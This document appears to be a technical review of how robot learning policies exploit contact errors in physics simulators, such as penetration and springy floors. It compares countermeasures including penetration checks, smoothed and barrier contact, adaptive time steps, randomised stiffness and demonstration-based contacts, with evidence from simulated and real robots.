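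The method clearly helped the policy learn to insert pegs, but the experiment doesn't show that it stopped a working exploit. If the unchecked policy had learned to succeed by penetrating the socket, its success rate would have been high when every success counted and would have dropped under the strict limit. It was low in both cases. Perhaps deep overlaps made the returns noisy, because the simulator's correction could push the peg in or throw it out regardless of the policy's commands. Tang and colleagues don't test this explanation or explain why each part achieved so little alone.

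On the real robot, policies trained with the full method completed 100 of 120 insertions: 46 of 60 with pegs, 37 of 40 with gears and 17 of 20 with electrical connectors not seen in training. When the robot also had to pick up and place the parts, it completed 107 of 120. Almost all failures occurred because a part slipped in the gripper or wedged in its socket. The robot experiments didn't include a policy trained without the penetration check, so they show that policies trained this way can transfer, but not how much the check contributed.

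### How a policy can satisfy the depth check

Once depth affects the return, a policy can learn to reduce the measured depth without avoiding overlap, for example by overlapping only when depth isn't being measured. Tang and colleagues describe the penetration check as running each episode, but they compute the distance reward at every time step. If the check uses only one pose per episode, the peg could cut through a wall and be clear of it when the check runs. Using the maximum depth over all time steps would prevent this but require many more mesh queries.

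Even with continuous measurement, a peg could pass through a thin wall without exceeding the cut-off, because no point inside a 2 mm wall is more than 1 mm from a surface. The sampled points can also miss small features. If 1,000 points fill a square peg 16 mm wide and 50 mm long, they are about 2.3 mm apart, and a narrow ridge on the socket can fit between them.

The weight also depends on whether the method uses the maximum or the mean depth of the points. The paper's text and algorithm use the maximum, but a table in its appendix uses the mean. If 10 of 1,000 points lie 5 mm deep and the rest don't penetrate, the maximum is 5 mm and the method discards the episode. The mean is 0.05 mm, which gives a weight of 0.95 in the example above.

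A policy may also earn more by penetrating, even after the penalty. At a depth of 0.9 mm, which is more than the clearance around Tang and colleagues' pegs, the example weight is 0.28. An episode that earns 400 at that depth counts as 113, which is still more than an episode that earns 100 without penetration.

The check also covers only the peg and the socket, so simulated fingers could sink into the peg and hold it more firmly than real ones without affecting the return. This would fit the slipping on the real robot, but Tang and colleagues suspect that the real gripper was too weak.

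A sounder evaluation would measure penetration in a way the policy had no opportunity to adapt to, for example by checking more points than were used in training, at every time step and between all pairs of bodies.

### Smoothing hard contact

The ETH team whose simulated quadruped used a springy floor as a trampoline also developed a contact model without the spring. Their solver computes the force that hard contact would require and multiplies it by

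*s*(δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κδ)),

where δ is the penetration depth, negative when the foot is above the floor. The sharpness κ, in units of 1/m, sets how abruptly the force appears:

| κ | Factor 1 cm above the floor | 1 mm above | 1 mm deep | 1 cm deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |

A penalty spring pushes harder the deeper the foot sinks, whereas the smoothed force is limited because the factor never exceeds 1. Apart from any penetration correction, the floor can therefore stop a foot but cannot store the energy of a landing and throw the robot back up.

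Smoothing mainly helps algorithms that learn from the simulator's derivatives, such as SHAC. Schwarke and colleagues tried raising κ from 100 to 1,000 during training. Because the slope of the factor at the surface is κ/4, this makes the slope ten times steeper and the transition ten times narrower. The policy first learns from smooth derivatives, then must keep earning reward on an almost hard floor. The team considered this schedule the most promising option for real robots.

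#### Transfer to a quadruped

*DiffSim2Real* transferred such policies to a real ANYmal D. The team first checked the simulator by training policies with proximal policy optimization and running them in Isaac Sim, which uses hard contact. They then switched to SHAC, but the same set-up did not produce the behaviour they wanted. To get a reasonable gait, they had to use simplified, smaller inertia values for the robot and combine rewards from two earlier projects. They also varied the simulated physics during training and modelled the motors with a simple controller whose torque limit depended on speed.

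The robot walked after training only on flat ground, and SHAC needed less than a tenth as many samples as proximal policy optimization. But training was sensitive to the physical parameters and the reward, and the gait was no better than those from the best conventional methods. *DiffSim2Real* gives no success rate on hardware and doesn't mention a schedule for κ, so it is evidence for smoothed contact in general but not for the schedule.

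In 2025, Schwarke and colleagues transferred a controller to a real robot. According to their video on Tech Briefs, it follows arbitrary velocity commands and withstands disturbances.

The model applies contact force slightly above the surface, which a policy could exploit. At a κ of 100, a foot 1 cm above the floor already receives about a quarter of the force that would stop it. A policy could learn to skim the ground without touching it, but on a real floor the foot would drop that last centimetre. Raising κ narrows the region above the floor where this force acts.

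#### How sharp is sharp enough

Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, tested how much smoothing a humanoid can tolerate. They used the same contact model to train a simulated Unitree G1 to imitate four 15-second recordings of running, jumping, fighting and dancing. They kept the training procedure the same at three values of κ, then ran each policy five times in MuJoCo:

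| κ in training | Falls in 20 runs in MuJoCo | Extra foot penetration in training, compared with MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 10.6 to 13.5 mm |
| 100 | 16 | 8.1 to 10.8 mm |
| 300 | 0 | 2.9 to 3.4 mm |

At a κ of 100, the ETH quadruped still walked under hard contact, but the humanoid fell in 16 of 20 runs. A setting that is safe for one robot and task may therefore be too soft for another. The falls show that the humanoid policies depended on the soft contact, but not that they gained extra reward from it. MuJoCo's contacts are also compliant, so the floor in this test wasn't perfectly rigid.

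Sharper contact makes the derivatives erratic, and at the stiff setting ordinary SHAC stalled at a low reward. To address this, Aditya and colleagues have the simulator create ten copies of the robot whenever a contact force exceeds 400 N, which is more than the robot's weight. The position and speed of the contacting foot vary between copies by about 1 cm and 2 cm/s. The simulator runs all ten for two control steps with the same commands and averages the results. Differentiating through this average gives a steadier signal than differentiating through any single copy.

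According to the paper, the simulated motion still uses stiff contact, which is true of each copy. But the simulation continues from the averaged state, so the averaging also affects the motion. If a foot has left the floor in half of the copies but not in the others, the average is a state that no copy reached.

The policies performed the motions on a real G1 without further training. The team presents this as qualitative evidence, with videos instead of success rates. It compared κ values only in simulation.

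Proximal policy optimization can train under hard contact directly, so it doesn't need smoothing, but it requires many more samples. Aditya and colleagues' method reached comparable rewards with less than a tenth as many. It also tracked three of the four motions more accurately in MuJoCo, though the difference for dancing was small. Proximal policy optimization had a slightly lower error on the fourth motion, jumping, but its policy kept both feet on the ground.

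### Contact models that forbid overlap

A simulator can also prevent overlap altogether. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Midas*, built a robot simulator on a method from computer graphics called incremental potential contact. At each time step, the simulator looks for the motion that minimises a total energy. Contact adds a barrier term to this energy, and in the method's standard form the term for a gap *d* smaller than a threshold *r* is proportional to

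−(*d* − *r*)² ln(*d*/*r*).

The barrier is zero at *d* = *r* and grows without limit as the gap closes. The simulator also checks the whole path of each proposed movement and shortens the movement if the bodies would collide on the way. Bodies that start apart therefore stay apart, so fast objects cannot tunnel through thin walls.

Chen and colleagues compared Midas with Bullet on several tasks. In one, a gripper picked up a cup with walls about 2 mm thick. In Bullet, one jaw passed completely through the wall, and the cup stayed stuck to the gripper when the jaws opened. In Midas, the gripper handled the cup normally, and the jaws did not penetrate it even with ten times the force.

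#### A learned policy that overlaps in Bullet

The team also trained a policy in each simulator to lower a cylinder of 35 mm radius into a container of 40 mm inner radius. The reward favoured downward motion inside the container and included a bonus for reaching the target depth quickly, but no penalty for overlap. After about 20 training iterations, the policy succeeded in over 90% of tests in Midas and about 75% in Bullet.

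After 30 iterations, Chen and colleagues ran 200 tests and recorded where each inserted cylinder ended up. An upright cylinder fits only if its centre is within 5 mm of the container's axis. Every inserted cylinder met this condition in Midas, but 95% of those in Bullet did not, so they overlapped the container.

This is one of the clearest published cases of a learned policy succeeding while bodies overlap, because the overlap appears in the geometry and in most of the successes. It doesn't prove an exploit, though, because Chen and colleagues didn't replay the Bullet policy in Midas to see whether it could insert the cylinder without overlap.

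When the cylinder's radius was 39 mm, leaving only 1 mm of clearance, the policy succeeded in 85% of 100 tests in Midas and 2% in Bullet. This difference may come from Bullet's collision margin rather than from penetration. Chen and colleagues note that the margin is fixed at 1 mm, which kept a 9 mm beam from fitting into a 10 mm notch in another test. A margin that large could also fill the cylinder's entire clearance.

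All these results come from simulation, and the paper gives no simulation speeds. Midas represents each rigid part with 12 variables instead of the usual six, and has to check every proposed movement for collisions. The barrier also leaves a layer of compliance just outside the surface, where a loaded contact can store energy. At the smallest threshold that Chen and colleagues mention, about 0.1 micrometres, this layer is too thin to matter, but a thick one could behave like a springy floor without any overlap.

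#### Hard-contact solvers

Dojo, another robot simulator, solves the full nonlinear complementarity problem. It uses an interior-point method, which replaces the exact condition *d* · *f* = 0 with

*d* · *f* = ρ

and reduces the small number ρ towards zero as it approaches the solution. Any remaining ρ leaves a loaded contact slightly apart instead of overlapping. Dojo also uses this relaxed problem to compute derivatives, so they vary smoothly across the moment of contact.

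Dojo removes most of what a policy could gain from contact springs. However, *DiffSim2Real* lists it as running on conventional processors, more slowly than its alternatives and without parallel simulation. Aditya and colleagues add that training with the derivatives it computes can get stuck in poor solutions. Since training a policy may take billions of simulated steps, a slower but more accurate simulator may be more useful for replaying finished policies than for training them.

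### Making contact springs behave better

Vuong and Pham keep compliant contact but limit its total stiffness, so that extra contact points don't make a surface stiffer. In the simplest version, each of *N* points gets an equal share, *K*/*N*, of a fixed stiffness *K*, so the stored energy doesn't jump when the number of points changes. Limiting the number of points also speeds up simulation. In addition to the sliding box experiment, they used this method to train a policy that inserted a part with two pins on a real robot. But the surface still gives under load, so a policy could bounce on it.

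Errors can also arise when a fixed time step is too long for a stiff contact. *Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients* (Paulus, Geist et al., 2025) addresses this with DiffMJX, a modified version of MJX. DiffMJX computes each step with two formulas of different accuracy and estimates the error from the difference between their results. If the estimated error is too large, it tries again with a shorter step. This makes steps short during collisions and long between them, so feet penetrate less before the simulator responds, and the contact returns closer to the right amount of energy.

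DiffMJX also provides derivatives for bodies that haven't touched yet. To do this, it calculates a hypothetical weak contact force that acts across a gap, between 1 cm and 1 m wide in the experiments. If this force acted in the simulation itself, a quadruped would hover above the floor, so Paulus and colleagues use it only to calculate derivatives. The adaptive time steps, by contrast, affect the simulated motion as well.

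The team tested DiffMJX on the same recorded cube tosses that Acosta and colleagues used. They estimated the cube's side length by adjusting the simulated cube until its motion matched the recordings. An improved version of MJX with fixed time steps came within about 5% of the true 10 cm, and adaptive time steps reduced the error further. When the estimate started at 14 cm, the simulated cube sank so deep into the table that the adaptive simulation slowed drastically, and the team had to stop those runs.

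DiffMJX lets gradient-based training use stiff contact settings that would otherwise give wrong derivatives. If an engineer chooses a springy contact, DiffMJX simulates that spring accurately, so a policy can still bounce on it. Its shorter steps during collisions increase computing time, and users have to choose how much error to allow. Paulus and colleagues used DiffMJX with predictive control in simulation, not to train policies for a real robot.

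### Changing the simulator's settings

Most robotics teams use an existing engine and can change its settings more easily than its contact model. A shorter time step reduces how far a body can travel between contact checks. At 1 m/s, going from 120 to 1,000 steps per second reduces this distance from 8.3 to 1 mm, but requires over eight times as many steps. Tang and colleagues used 120 steps per second because it was the highest practical rate on their hardware. A shorter step doesn't harden a contact that is soft by design. In MuJoCo, a floor with a time constant of 0.02 seconds is just as soft at a 1 ms step as at 5 ms.

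More solver iterations help when the solver stops too early, as in Bullet and PhysX. For the 10 kg box on a 0.1 kg plate, plain Gauss-Seidel needs about 230 sweeps to reduce the error to a tenth, compared with PyBullet's default limit of 50. For the two arms that press a 0.1 kg box between them, it needs about 58. The solver runs the extra sweeps for every simulated robot, even one that isn't touching anything difficult. More iterations change little in MuJoCo because its solver normally converges already.

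A lower cap on the correction speed weakens launches but prolongs overlap. For the 2 cm overlap in the PhysX example, lowering the cap from 1 to 0.2 m/s shrinks the hop from about 5 cm to 2 mm. But the overlap lasts 100 ms instead of 20 ms, which is long enough for five commands at 50 per second. This tradeoff might suit a walking robot, but a gripper would have more time to use the overlap to hold or push an object. Leaving a cap on for whole episodes can also do harm, as Zhou and colleagues found.

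Adding damping can also reduce a robot's bouncing, but unrealistic damping can cause transfer problems. Tang and colleagues' policies initially stopped short of their targets on the real robot. They fixed this partly by removing the kind of unphysical friction and damping that engineers often add to simulations for stability.

#### Randomising contact stiffness

Varying the contact stiffness *k* during training makes it harder for a policy to depend on one particular floor. The period of a bounce is proportional to 1/√*k*, so a hundredfold range of stiffness changes the period by a factor of ten, and a push timed for a soft floor comes too late on a stiff one.

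The range of contact stiffness used in training should include nearly rigid contact. Suppose a bouncing gait earns 10% more reward than an ordinary gait on a soft floor but none on a rigid floor, because the robot falls. If the policy can't tell the floors apart, bouncing earns less on average than the ordinary gait once more than about 9% of episodes use the rigid floor. If the policy can distinguish the floors using its sensor readings, it may keep bouncing on soft ones. This is harmless on hardware as long as the policy identifies the real floor as rigid and walks normally.

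The best hardware evidence for varied softness is still Singh and colleagues' comparison of humanoid policies, which rests on few trials.

Randomising the simulated physics also has drawbacks. *DiffSim2Real* found that stronger randomisation slowed training. Tang and colleagues avoided randomising the physics for peg insertion because they already knew their system well, and they warn that randomisation can reduce precision. Randomising stiffness has no effect on contacts that a collision filter has switched off, because those contacts produce no force at any stiffness.

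### Restricting a policy to contacts seen in reality

*ConCent* uses one real demonstration to determine which contacts a policy should make. Its procedure has four stages:

1. A camera that records colour and depth films the demonstration, and software tracks points on the objects.
2. The simulator represents each object as a group of small spheres and replays the robot's recorded actions. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the spheres until the simulated objects move like the real ones.
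3. A final replay records which parts touch and in what order. For inserting a block, the gripper first touches the block, the block then touches the box around the hole, and finally it touches the hole's inner wall.
4. Proximal policy optimization trains a policy that earns reward for reproducing these contacts. The reward depends on the pair of contact points that is furthest apart, so the policy can't neglect one contact to perfect another.

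The trained policy relies on exact object positions, which a real robot doesn't have. The team therefore uses this policy to generate simulated episodes with realistic images, then trains a second policy on those episodes to work from camera images.

The test task was to put a 40 mm block through a 42 mm square hole. The paper describes the clearance as about 2 mm per side, but these dimensions leave 2 mm in total, or 1 mm per side for a centred block. The team compared four versions on the real robot, with the same 20 starting positions for each. All four used *ConCent*'s own policy for picking up and aligning the block, so only the insertion differed:

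| Contact shapes fitted to the demonstration | Reward | Successful insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Demonstrated contacts | 16 of 20 |
| Yes | Hand-designed | 10 of 20 |
| No | Demonstrated contacts | 4 of 20 |
| No | Hand-designed | 6 of 20 |

Researchers rarely test such a method on hardware with its parts removed one at a time, as they did here. Fitting the contact shapes seems to matter most. Without it, rewarding the demonstrated contacts didn't help, and the block hit the rim, shifted in the gripper and jammed. With fitted shapes, the contact reward raised successes from 10 to 16. This result is less certain, because a difference at least that large would occur in about one in ten such comparisons even if the two rewards were equally good.

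Fitting the simulation reduced the block's average position error during insertion from 13.1 to 9.1 mm when the team replayed the demonstration, but the error was still many times the clearance. The policy succeeded anyway, perhaps because it could correct the block's position as it moved, while the replay could not.

*ConCent* also reduces the computation needed to simulate contact. Of 512 spheres on the objects' surfaces, only the 78 that took part in the demonstrated contacts produce contact forces in training. The distance penalty described earlier applies to the rest. With 256 simulated robots in parallel, this made training about 1.3 times as fast. With 512 or more robots, simulating contact for all the spheres exceeded the simulator's fixed limit on contacts, so the simulator dropped some contacts and training broke down in all three runs. The reduced version remained stable.

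The main remaining risk is that a policy could make the right contacts in the right order but press too deep. The penalty discourages overlap between the other parts, but *ConCent* describes no depth limit for the contacts it rewards. The method also needs a good demonstration, and may exclude a better way of doing the task that the demonstrator didn't use. The team has tested it on only one kind of task, inserting a single rigid object with a two-fingered gripper.

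### Comparing the methods

The methods address different exploits, so engineers can combine them. For example, a team could train with randomised stiffness, exclude episodes with deep penetration and then run the trained policy in a simulator that forbids overlap.

| Method | Opening it closes | What it leaves open | Cost | Hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding and weighting returns (Tang and colleagues) | Reward from measured overlap | Overlap that the check misses | Mesh check, discarded episodes | 100 of 120 insertions, no robot test without it |
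| Smoothed hard contact (Schwarke and colleagues) | Energy from a springy floor | Force above the surface | Custom simulator, careful tuning | Transfer to ANYmal D and G1, no comparison of softness on robots |
| Barrier contact (Midas) | Overlap and tunnelling | Small cushion outside the surface | Extra variables and path checks, no speeds reported | None |
| Hard-contact solver (Dojo) | Most energy from contact springs | Small gap under load | Slow, no parallel simulation | No walking policy by late 2024 |
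| Bounded stiffness (Vuong and Pham) | Energy from extra contact points | Soft contact | Low, fewer contacts to solve | Two-pin insertion |
| Adaptive time steps (DiffMJX) | Energy errors during impacts | Softness chosen by the user | More steps during collisions | Cube recordings only |
| Shorter fixed steps | Deep entry between checks | Softness chosen by the user | Proportional to the number of steps | Not isolated |
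| More solver iterations | Overlap from an unfinished solution | Softness, tunnelling | More computing in every step | Not isolated |
| Capped correction speed | Fast launches | Longer overlap | Almost none | Not isolated |
| Randomised stiffness (Singh and colleagues) | Dependence on one softness | Disabled contacts | Slower training | Humanoid comparison with few trials |
| Demonstrated contacts (*ConCent*) | Contacts absent from the demonstration | Depth of the contacts it keeps | Demonstration, fitting and image generation | 16 of 20, against 4 to 10 with parts removed |
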